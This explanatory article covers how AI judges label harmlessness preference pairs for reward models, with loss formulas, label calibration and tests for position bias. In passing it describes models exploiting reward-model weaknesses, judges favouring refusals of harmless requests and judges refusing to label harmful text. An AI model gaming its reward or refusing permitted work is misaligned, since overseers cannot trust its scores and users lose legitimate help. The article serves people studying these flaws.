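# AI-labelled preference data for reward models, and the biases of the AI judges that label it

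## How comparisons labelled by an AI become a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use it to train another model, which writes responses for the reward model to score. The training procedure then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model learns how to score from preference pairs, each of which holds one prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better.

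People used to supply all the labels, hence the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Now a language model, called an AI judge, often supplies them instead, and the pairs it labels are called AI-labelled comparisons. The switch began with labels for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic without any human labels for harm. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts their method as the earliest documented large-scale use of machine-made data in RLHF.

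### One harmful request, start to finish

Bai and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One reply names a made-up app for doing this. The other advises against it because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. In the paper, the second reply is a revision of the first, but here the two serve as a preference pair, with the refusal as A and the helpful but harmful reply as B.

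The developer puts the request and both replies into a prompt for the judge, adds a written principle about harm, and asks which reply is better by that principle. The judge outputs a probability for each reply, say 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and these probabilities are used as the label.

The labelled pair then becomes part of a large dataset. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness. A developer usually builds the reward model from an existing language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number as the reply's score. Training adjusts the model's weights until the preferred reply in each pair tends to score higher. Lambert notes that developers commonly train for one pass through the data because more passes risk overfitting.

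The judge is not used after this point. The model being trained writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without the penalty the model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model and get high scores for responses that are no better. If all goes well, the finished model declines the wifi request and says why.

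The judge's labels therefore affect the trained model indirectly, through the reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, which means copying one model's behaviour into another. The reward model then scores many responses that the judge never labelled.

The word "policy" can be confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. In safety work, it is a document that defines what counts as harmful. "Trained model" is a clearer name for the first, and "written safety policy" for the second.

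### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

A label is a choice and a reward is a number. The formula that connects them comes from two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the refusal in the wifi example scores 2.2 points above the harmful reply, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)), or about 0.90, and it falls to about 0.10 if the refusal scores 2.2 points below.

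The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. A comparison between two harmful replies therefore trains the reward model to rank the less harmful one higher, but not to score both as unacceptable.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are, which is the loss. A hard label is a plain choice: A is better. The loss for it is

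loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

When A scores 2.2 higher than B and the hard label is A, the loss is −log 0.90, about 0.11. If the judge had chosen B, the loss would be −log 0.10, about 2.3, and training would strongly push B's score up relative to A's.

A soft label is a probability q that A is better. The loss becomes a weighted mixture of the two cases:

loss = −[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

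where P is the formula's probability for A. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, already used this form when they had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and a tie put half on each. AI judges fill in the values between, because their probabilities come for free.

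Soft and hard labels lead to different rewards. Suppose the judge gives A only 0.7. At a gap of 2.2 the loss is about 0.77, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the gap shrinks to 0.85, where the formula also gives 0.7. With a hard label the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it a little more, however wide the gap already is.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that its choice is right for roughly 70% of the pairs it labels 0.7. The advantage disappeared when they let the judge reason in writing before answering, because the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which left probabilities close to 0 or 1. Training improved when they clamped these labels to between 20% and 80%, and improved further with 40% to 60%. With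 a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by just 0.41, so clamping this tightly keeps the judge's choice but discards nearly all the information about its confidence.

### Why harmlessness labels went to AI judges first

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent. At those rates, labelling the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would cost upwards of $180,000 with people and less than $2,000 with an AI judge. Lee and colleagues at Google earlier estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper.

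AI labelling also saves time. A developer who changes the definition of harm has to brief human annotators again and wait for new labels, but with an AI judge the developer only edits the prompt and reruns it. Bai and colleagues give this as one of their motivations. Human data collection is also slow to start. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the early batches while still working out the goals.

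Both reasons would apply to any kind of label. For harmlessness labels, an AI judge also spares people from having to read most of the harmful replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers made Anthropic's earlier dataset. They had to bait a model into harmful replies, read two of them at each turn and pick the more harmful one. The core dataset holds 42,000 of these comparisons.

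The human labels had also disappointed. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Meanwhile, language models were getting better at recognising harm. The team tested them on 438 comparisons, about half of which were written to be harder and mostly concerned subtle harms. Accuracy rose with model size and when the models wrote out their reasoning. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than the team's biggest, which had 52 billion parameters, would compete with reward models trained on human labels.

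Lee and colleagues later compared the two sources of labels directly by training one model on AI labels and another on human labels for the same task. People then rated each response as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels, and 64% from the model before either training. The two sources of labels did about equally well on helpful dialogue, so the advantage of AI labels was specific to harmlessness. The harmlessness measure is easy to satisfy, though, because a model that declined every request would score 100%.

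### What a human label is worth as a standard

Developers usually check a judge by measuring its human agreement, the share of comparisons on which the judge and human annotators choose the same response. Lee and colleagues compute it by rounding each soft label to a single choice, so that 0.6 counts as 1, and counting matches. A figure of 75% is better than it sounds, because human annotators also disagree with each other.

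The contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), whereas random choices would agree on half. A separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3%. Safety seems harder to agree on. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 66.53% of the time about which response was safer and 69.00% about which was more helpful. When they gave a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

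Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each find it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 66.5% of pairs, p is about 0.79. A judge that was always right would then match one of these annotators on only about 79% of pairs, and a judge that matched the annotator on 85% would have to be repeating some of the annotator's mistakes.

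Averaging ratings from more annotators gives a more stable standard for testing a judge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. On an agreement coefficient where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's o3 model as judge scored 0.583 against the average human rating, while a single worker scored 0.320 against the average of the others. The judge predicted the crowd's ratings better than a typical worker did, but this is evidence of the judge's accuracy only to the extent that the crowd was right.

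Some of the disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs in PRISM, a widely used collection of human ratings, and on about a third in PluriHarms, another such dataset.

Some disagreement depends on the material. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) agreed most on prompts that were completely harmful or completely safe. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), because the study deliberately used borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong. Other disagreement is about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disputes among experts over mental-health safety to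 differing clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging cannot resolve them. In such cases there is no hidden right answer for p to refer to, so somebody has to decide which standard applies and put it in the written safety policy.

Preference labels also depend on who gives them and what question they are asked. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large disagreement between crowdworkers and experts on individual comparisons. It also notes that few datasets allow this check, because most don't keep several people's labels for the same item. Asking which answer is better is a poor way to find out which is safer, whoever does the labelling. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of answers and also rated each answer for safety. In 46% of about 5,000 comparisons, the preferred answer's harmlessness rating was equal to or lower than the rejected answer's.

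### Random error and bias

A judge's rate of agreement with humans also doesn't show whether its errors follow a pattern, and this limit matters more for AI judges than for people. Suppose two judges each score 85% on 100 pairs like the wifi one, for which careful experts have settled the right answer. The first judge's 15 errors follow no pattern. In all 15 of the second judge's errors, it mistook a harmful reply that opened with an apology for the safe one.

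The scattered mistakes are random error, which varies from pair to pair and tends to cancel out as labels accumulate. The apology mistakes are bias. Because they favor apologies each time, a larger dataset repeats them, and the reward model learns to score apologies higher.

Random error is fairly easy to model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap in reward. A constant like this can't model bias, because bias depends on what the responses contain or how the judge sees them.

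Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. *TaP* (2025) supports the part about noise. Its human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and its AI annotators on more than 90%. AI annotators agree less on safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of them conflicted on 10 to 20% of items from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, even when both came from the same model family. The rule also understates human bias, given the crowdworkers who kept rewarding evasive replies.

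High agreement among judges is also ambiguous evidence, because they would agree if they were all right and equally if they had all learned the same mistake in training. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, for instance by showing a judge the same two replies in the opposite order and checking whether its preference changes.

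## Sampling response pairs and asking the judge which is less harmful

A judge can only compare the replies it is shown, so the developer first chooses which pairs to collect. A reward model learns from the differences between two replies to the same prompt. If every pair contains a refusal and a dangerous answer, the labels provide no direct information about which of two refusals is better or when refusing is a mistake.

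### Four kinds of pair

The wifi request produces the simplest kind of pair, a refusal and a harmful answer. Such pairs teach the reward model to score refusing above helping when a request is dangerous. They are usually easy to label, but the two replies differ in more than harmfulness. The refusal is probably also shorter and more apologetic, and the reward model may learn to reward those traits too.

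Sometimes both replies in a pair are harmful. For example, one might name a made-up hacking app while the other gives instructions that work. Training on labels for such pairs helps the reward model distinguish degrees of harm. This is most useful early in training, when the model being trained may hardly ever refuse and the reward model has to rank that model's harmful answers.

Two safe replies to a harmful request differ mainly in how they refuse. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, a model might say only "I can't answer that", or it might explain its objection and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. Bai and colleagues wanted the fuller reply, and some of their test comparisons pair an evasive reply with one that is both harmless and helpful. Pairs of safe replies become common once a model has had some safety training. Lee and colleagues found so many equally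 safe replies that they stopped ranking them for harmlessness and had people rate each reply separately.

The remaining kind of pair sets a refusal against a safe answer to a harmless request, such as how to reset the password on a home router. It can teach a model not to refuse needlessly, but only if the developer asks the judge a suitable question. Neither reply is harmful, so a judge asked to pick the less harmful one has no reason to pick the useful one. It may even pick the refusal because refusing seems safer, and many such labels would train the model to refuse too much. Bai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using AI labels only for prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, and human labels for helpfulness.

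### Where the two replies come from

The simplest method is to sample twice from one model. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different replies. Bai and colleagues took both replies from the model they were about to train further with reinforcement learning. They suspected that this gave better results, because the reward model learns from the sort of replies it will later score. As training changes the model, its replies become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Lee and colleagues call the reward model "stale" by then, and note that collecting new pairs and training a new reward model takes time.

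Two samples from one model also tend to be alike. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and helps otherwise. The chance that a pair contains one refusal and one harmful answer is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. About 90% of pairs will contain two refusals, and one in 400 will contain two harmful answers. A model that refuses even more often will produce fewer pairs that differ clearly in safety.

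Sampling from several models gives more variety. For one of their other tasks, Lee and colleagues used summaries that often came in pairs written by different models. For harmlessness, a developer could get plenty of contrast by pairing a cautious model with one trained only to be helpful. But if one model wrote nearly all the safe replies, the reward model can fit the labels by recognising that model's style. A judge may also favour replies from a model related to itself.

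*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, uses two versions of each prompt to get a pair of contrasting replies from a single model. The versions differ only in a short description in parentheses just before the reply, which calls for a harmless response in one and a harmful response in the other. The method automatically labels the reply to the "harmless" version as preferred, so it needs no judge.

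The team gives two rules for writing each pair of descriptions. The two descriptions should push the replies in opposite directions on harm, and they should otherwise be as similar as possible, because any other difference in wording could affect the replies and, through them, the reward model. In practice, the second rule often deserved more attention. For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs and drew one pair at random each time.

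This method labels each reply by what the model was told to write, even when the model wrote something else. Yang and colleagues used the base versions of LLaMA, which had no safety training and usually followed either description. A current chat model might well refuse to write the harmful reply, which would leave a pair of refusals with one marked as better for no good reason.

Yang and colleagues compared contrasting prompts with ordinary AI labelling by having people judge replies from models trained with each method. The two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. Contrasting prompts won on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38 when LLaMA-7B produced the preference data, and by 4.71 to 4.29 when the larger LLaMA-30B did. Ordinary labelling depends on how well the judge can tell two similar replies apart, so a better judge should narrow the gap. Judges are now far stronger than either LLaMA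 model, so the advantage of contrasting prompts is probably even smaller.

Plain fine-tuning on the replies to the "harmless" version, with no pairs and no reward model, did about as well on harmlessness when the data came from LLaMA-7B, scoring 4.49 against 4.51 for the full method. For that model, most of the gain in harmlessness seems to have come from asking for harmless replies. Using pairs of contrasting replies helped more on the other tasks, helpfulness and story outlines.

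### Clear pairs and close pairs

Yang and colleagues' argument against ordinary labelling is mostly about close pairs. In their example, a user wants to call someone an offensive name. One reply suggests doing it in a tweet, and the other suggests making the claim more general. Both are bad advice, and it is hard to say which is worse. LLaMA-7B as judge gave them probabilities of 0.422 and 0.577, and about 60% of its labels were closer to even than that.

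A soft label of 0.577 trains the reward model towards only a small score gap between the two responses, about 0.31. But when most labels are this close to 0.5, their errors can outweigh the signal from the few clear labels.

More capable judges have trouble with close pairs too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers one at a time on a ten-point scale. The average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. When the same judges had to choose between the two answers, the winner often changed between runs for many questions with almost no gap in score. A hard label on such a pair is close to random, but it looks like any other label in the dataset.

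One remedy is to discard close pairs. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a dataset of questions about European financial regulation, keeps a pair only if three judges prefer the same answer and at least one scores it 1.5 or more points above the other. The judges agreed on 858 of 2,134 questions, and only 359 pairs, or 17% of the total, met both conditions. A milder remedy is to let the judge declare a tie. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows this for indistinguishable replies and requires the judge to state its confidence. A developer can store a tie as a soft label of 0.5.

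Filtering out close pairs leaves the easy ones. Yang and colleagues concede that a classifier normally benefits from examples near the boundary it has to learn, but they give these up for more accurate labels. This is a serious loss for harmlessness, because a model is most likely to handle blatant requests correctly already, whereas a question about how phishing emails work calls for a finer distinction. Discarding close pairs makes sense when the judge is weak, but if it is strong, it seems better to keep them with soft labels or have people label them.

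The mix of pairs also affects how often a judge agrees with human annotators. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, and their best prompt reached 78%. They didn't filter the harmlessness pairs this way, and the best prompt reached 72%. Some of that difference may come from the pairs rather than the task.

### How Constitutional AI labels a pair

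Bai and colleagues created 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons, each from a different prompt designed to draw out harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335.

Labelling each pair starts with drawing one principle at random from a list of 16, and the judge sees only that principle. Most of the principles are variations on choosing the less harmful reply, but they stress different things. One is about racism, sexism and social bias, and another is about what would be suitable for families. Three are about avoiding replies that sound preachy, condemnatory or overly reactive, three mention helpfulness, and two concern only how friendly or respectful the reply is.

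Because the principles are drawn at random, the reward model learns from something like an average of them. Suppose the judge compares a stern refusal with a gentle one, and would give the gentle one 0.9 under twelve of the principles and 0.3 under the other four. Over many similar pairs the labels average (12 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 16 = 0.75, and the reward model learns to score the gentle refusal about 1.1 higher. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from the whole list made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle throughout, though they judged this by inspection and did not measure it. They also say that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a wider group of people should write them in future.

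The second step is to turn the pair into a multiple-choice question. The prompt gives the conversation so far, then the principle, then the two replies marked (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". The judge was a pretrained language model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. To make "(A)" or "(B)" the natural continuation, the team put several solved questions before the real one. These few-shot examples have the same layout, each with its own randomly drawn principle.

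The team then takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the two options and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the soft label.

In a second version of the procedure, the judge reasoned in writing before it answered. The team replaced the pretrained model with a chat model trained to be helpful, which wrote better reasoning, and ended the prompt with a cue to think step by step. Because the reasoning usually settled the answer before the judge gave it, the team clamped the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

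Another way to recover a graded label is to sample several pieces of reasoning for each pair and average the results. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples slightly improved accuracy. But Lee and colleagues found that, on summaries, averaging 16 samples lowered agreement with humans from 78.0% to 76.2% when sampling randomness was low and to 72.8% when it was high, perhaps because randomness makes the reasoning worse.

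Crowdworkers judged the models trained on AI labels to be more harmless than those trained on human labels. The team reports that the models trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, though they added stock reassurances when trained for too long. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The models trained on AI labels started from one that had already been trained on its own corrected answers, whereas the others started from a plain pretrained model. The instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. The older human labels tended to favour evasive replies, but the workers who judged the finished models were told to prefer replies that included an explanation.

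### The RLAIF study

Lee and colleagues' comparison of AI and human labels is cleaner because both sets of labels covered the same pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset, and both trained models started from the same point. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model that had learned to follow instructions but not gone through reinforcement learning.

The judge's prompt has a short introduction, optional solved examples, the pair itself, and a closing phrase for the judge to complete with "1" or "2". For harmlessness, the judge has to choose the *most harmful* reply. In one of the two solved examples, a user asks how to put ransomware on someone's computer. The correct answer is the reply that recommends taking over the machine with a remote-access tool, rather than the one that mostly explains what ransomware is. The closing phrase is still "Preferred Response=", even though the judge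 is choosing the worse reply, so the developer has to reverse the label before training.

Lee and colleagues tried several variations of the prompt and measured how often the judge agreed with humans on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For harmlessness, the plain prompt reached 69.4% agreement. Adding one solved example raised this to 71.7%, and adding two raised it to 72.1%, the best result. More detailed instructions gave 70.1%, and written reasoning gave 70.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points at these sample sizes, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

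Solved examples helped on only one of the three tasks, harmlessness. The team suggests that the judge already understood the other two well enough. The examples may also have clarified the odd wording by showing that "preferred" meant "more harmful".

People rated the language model trained on AI labels harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels, even though the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with fewer of the held-out human labels (69.7%, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels). Response length does not explain the difference in harmlessness, which was 91% to 78% after a statistical correction for length.

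So training with the reward model that matched the human labels less well produced the safer model. This is probably because those labels were a poor standard, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers who made them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is related to its usefulness but cannot replace training a model with it and having people check the output.

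### One label, from raw probabilities to the stored number

This example uses the wifi pair again, with the refusal as A and the harmful reply as B. The judge is asked which is less harmful. The numbers are invented, but the steps match those in the two studies.

Language models usually report the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose the judge returns −0.36 for "A" and −2.66 for "B". As probabilities these are 0.70 and 0.07. The other 0.23 belongs to continuations that do not answer the question, such as a line break. Rescaling gives

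q = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.07) = 0.91

This is the soft label for the refusal. The judge's two log-probabilities differ by 2.30, and the reward model's loss on this label is lowest when its scores for the two responses differ by the same amount. Training on soft labels therefore pushes the reward model to reproduce the judge's log-probability differences.

Because the order of the replies can affect the judge's choice, Lee and colleagues ask twice, swapping the order the second time. If the judge gives "A" 0.20 and "B" 0.60 when the refusal is second, the refusal's share is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Averaging this with the 0.91 from the first order gives 0.83, the number to store with the prompt and the two replies. It corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6.

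If the developer had asked which reply is *more* harmful, the judge would have assigned the 0.83 to the harmful reply, and the developer would need to store 0.17 for it instead. Otherwise, the reward model would learn to prefer harmful replies. If the judge had reasoned in writing first and given the refusal 0.99, Bai and colleagues' clamp would reduce that to 0.60.

Rescaling can also hide a judge's failure to answer. Suppose the judge was about to refuse, with nearly all of its probability on the opening words of an apology and only 0.002 on "A" and 0.001 on "B". The rescaled label would be 0.67, which looks like a mild preference. A developer can catch such cases by checking the sum of the two raw probabilities before dividing by it.

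### Choosing between two replies or scoring each alone

Both studies are several years old, and recent pipelines differ from them. The judge is now usually a chat model with its own safety training, which neither the pretrained model of Bai and colleagues nor PaLM 2 Large had in the same form. Developers often read the verdict from the judge's written answer instead of its probabilities. *FinRegQA-EU* uses three judges from different developers to reduce the influence of any one model's biases. Some methods label new replies throughout training instead of building a dataset beforehand. A developer can also derive labels from a stored set of rules.

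The largest change is to have the judge score each reply separately, after which the developer compares the scores. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, tested both approaches on 1,000 pairs per task, including pairs from the Anthropic harmlessness dataset. In one condition, the judge rated the harmfulness of a single reply from 1 to 10. In the other, it saw both replies and chose between them, and the team averaged the judge's agreement with humans over both orders of the replies. The results for harmlessness were as follows.

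| Judge | Human agreement, scoring each reply alone | Human agreement, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 73.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 79.1% | 55.6% |

Single scoring does better than pairwise comparison for every judge, by about 11 points on average. He and colleagues think this is because a prompt with two replies is longer and harder to follow than a prompt with one.

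Having to read two replies can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges also had to do so in the other tasks, where the average advantage was only about 3.5 points for helpfulness and 6 for summaries. On harmlessness, the strongest judges also lost the most, and GPT-4 can surely tell a refusal from hacking instructions more than 56% of the time.

The wording of the question is a more likely cause. He et al.'s pairwise prompt for harmlessness follows the one from the RLAIF study, but has no solved examples to show what "preferred" means. It asks the judge to choose the most harmful reply and then complete the phrase "Preferred Response=". A judge that took "preferred" in its ordinary sense would name the less harmful reply instead. If GPT-4 did so on 40% of the pairs, and was otherwise as accurate as in single scoring, its agreement would fall from 79% to about 56%, almost exactly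 the observed figure. The single-score prompt avoids this ambiguity by defining 1 as harmless and 10 as extremely harmful. The results for helpfulness and summaries, where single scoring gains a few points, are therefore a better guide to its benefit.

The two Llama-3 models are missing from the table because they gave too many invalid answers on the harmlessness pairs for He and colleagues to report a result. The content apparently triggered their safety training. Such training can stop a chat model from labelling harmlessness data, because the task requires it to process harmful text.

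*FinRegQA-EU* notes that a judge that scores one answer at a time is easier to fool, with an answer written to exploit it, than a judge that compares two. Whole-number scores also produce ties, and the agreement figures in the table depend partly on how He and colleagues counted them, which they do not explain. A tie may be accurate for a close pair, but many ties leave the reward model with little to learn from.

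Lee and colleagues have a way around the ties. They read off the judge's probability for each score from 1 to 10 and take the weighted average:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, the weighted average is s = 7.1. Another reply whose most likely score is also 7 will rarely get exactly the same average. The team used these averages directly as the reward, with no reward model in between. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained the usual way with a judge of the same size 60% of the time. The team did not test this method on harmlessness.

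A judge that sees only one reply can also lack anything to compare it with. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the judge a reference answer, has it score each reply separately from 1 to 5, and checks whether the reply that people preferred gets the higher score. The reference raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for eleven open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These tests did not cover harmlessness, where a reference might be a reply that a safety specialist had approved.

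He and colleagues trained models with both kinds of label. Methods that learned from single scores needed only a third to a fifth as many labels as methods that learned from choices. But on the harmlessness task, all the models trained on AI labels wrote very short replies, averaging between 29 and 51 characters, while a model trained on human preferences averaged 115. Fifty characters is about the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request." That is too short to explain the objection or suggest something better, and rating replies only on harm does not penalise those omissions.

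## Position bias: when the order of the responses decides the label

When comparing two replies, many AI judges favour one because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and a model produces two refusals, a curt one and one that suggests asking for the password. If the judge picks whichever comes first, the label depends only on their order. The reward model doesn't receive the judge's prompt, so it learns from the label as if the chosen refusal were better.

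### The swap test

A developer can detect position bias by asking the judge about the same pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time. This works even if the developer doesn't know which reply is better, because a consistent judge picks the same reply in either order. If the judge answers "the first one" both times, it has picked a different reply each time, even though only the order changed.

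A single reversal after swapping the responses is weak evidence of position bias, because judges also change their verdicts at random, especially on close pairs. Random reversals should favour the first position about as often as the second, so the developer counts how many favour each and looks for an imbalance. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely word each time, removes most of the variation between runs.

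In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test. To get pairs of very similar answers, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 open-ended questions twice. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested three newer judges at temperature zero on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings. The judges in both studies could declare a tie.

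| Judge | Study | Pairs | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Zheng and colleagues | 80 | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Zheng and colleagues | 80 | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Zheng and colleagues | 80 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 2.7% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.1% | 79.4% |

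The figures for the newer judges leave out another 3% to 11% of pairs, on which the judge declared a tie in one order but not the other.

The early judges leaned towards the first answer and the newer ones towards the second. When shown pairs of summaries in both orders, the most extreme judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on only one. If people had a preference on all 794 pairs, the judge's agreement with them on those pairs would be 100% if their preferred summary was always shown second and 0% if it was always shown first. An agreement figure from a single fixed order can therefore be badly misleading, and He and colleagues averaged theirs over both orders.

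Haiku's result does not seem to be limited to news summaries. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on three collections of chatbot answers, showing them the answers in both orders. On the largest collection, Haiku 4.5 was among the five judges whose verdicts changed most often with the order.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows much less position bias. It chose the same position in both orders on 106 pairs, the second position on 68 and the first on 38. Many of these reversals could therefore be random. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of its position effect is indistinguishable from zero.

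None of the three newer judges is a flagship model, and a more capable judge may be less biased. Lee and colleagues found this trend within Google's PaLM 2 family. The largest version chose the same position after the two responses were swapped on 18% of pairs, a smaller one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. All these figures come from general tasks, but in safety comparisons, too, order can shift a reply's win rate by up to about 30 points.

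### Separating content from position

A developer can use the judge's answers from both orders to estimate what it would have answered without the bias. The calculation uses log-odds, which for a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below.

Let d be the log-odds that the judge would give reply A on content alone, and let b be the boost that a reply gets from coming first. When A is first, it gets the boost. When A is second, its rival gets it. So

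log-odds for A when first = d + b

log-odds for A when second = d − b

Adding the two equations removes b, and subtracting them removes d:

d = (log-odds when first + log-odds when second) / 2

b = (log-odds when first − log-odds when second) / 2

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A is first and 0.40 when it is second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum is 0.49, which is the content effect d, and half their difference is 0.90, which is the position effect b. Converting d back to a probability gives the corrected soft label, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.49)), or about 0.62. A negative b would mean that the judge favours whichever response comes second.

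A single order would not have been enough to separate position bias from preference, because a log-odds of 1.39 could come from an unbiased judge that clearly prefers A or from a biased judge that has no preference between the replies. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a version of the same model that also allows ties.

Lee and colleagues' simpler method, averaging the two probabilities, gives 0.60 instead of 0.62. The difference hardly matters with a moderate bias like this one, but it does matter when the bias is strong. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 corresponds to a b of about −4.7. Suppose a judge with that bias would give A a probability of 0.88 on content alone, so that d is 2. It would give A about 0.06 in first place and 0.999 in second. The average is 0.53, which makes a clear preference look like a toss-up, whereas the log-odds formula recovers 0.88.

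But the formula is very sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. If the judge in this example gave 0.99 instead of 0.999, the corrected label would drop from 0.88 to 0.72, while the average would stay at 0.53. If the judge gives only a verdict, the formula can't be used, because a verdict counts as a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds. Averaging still works, but it can produce only 0, 0.5 or 1.

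### Why close pairs suffer most

Under the same model, order matters most when two replies are similar in quality. The verdict follows position whenever b is larger than d in absolute value. If b is 0.90, this includes every pair where the judge's unbiased probability of picking A is between 0.29 and 0.71. For two equally good replies, swapping the order lowers the probability that the judge picks A from 0.71 to 0.29. For a pair with a d of 3, the swap lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.89, so A wins in either order.

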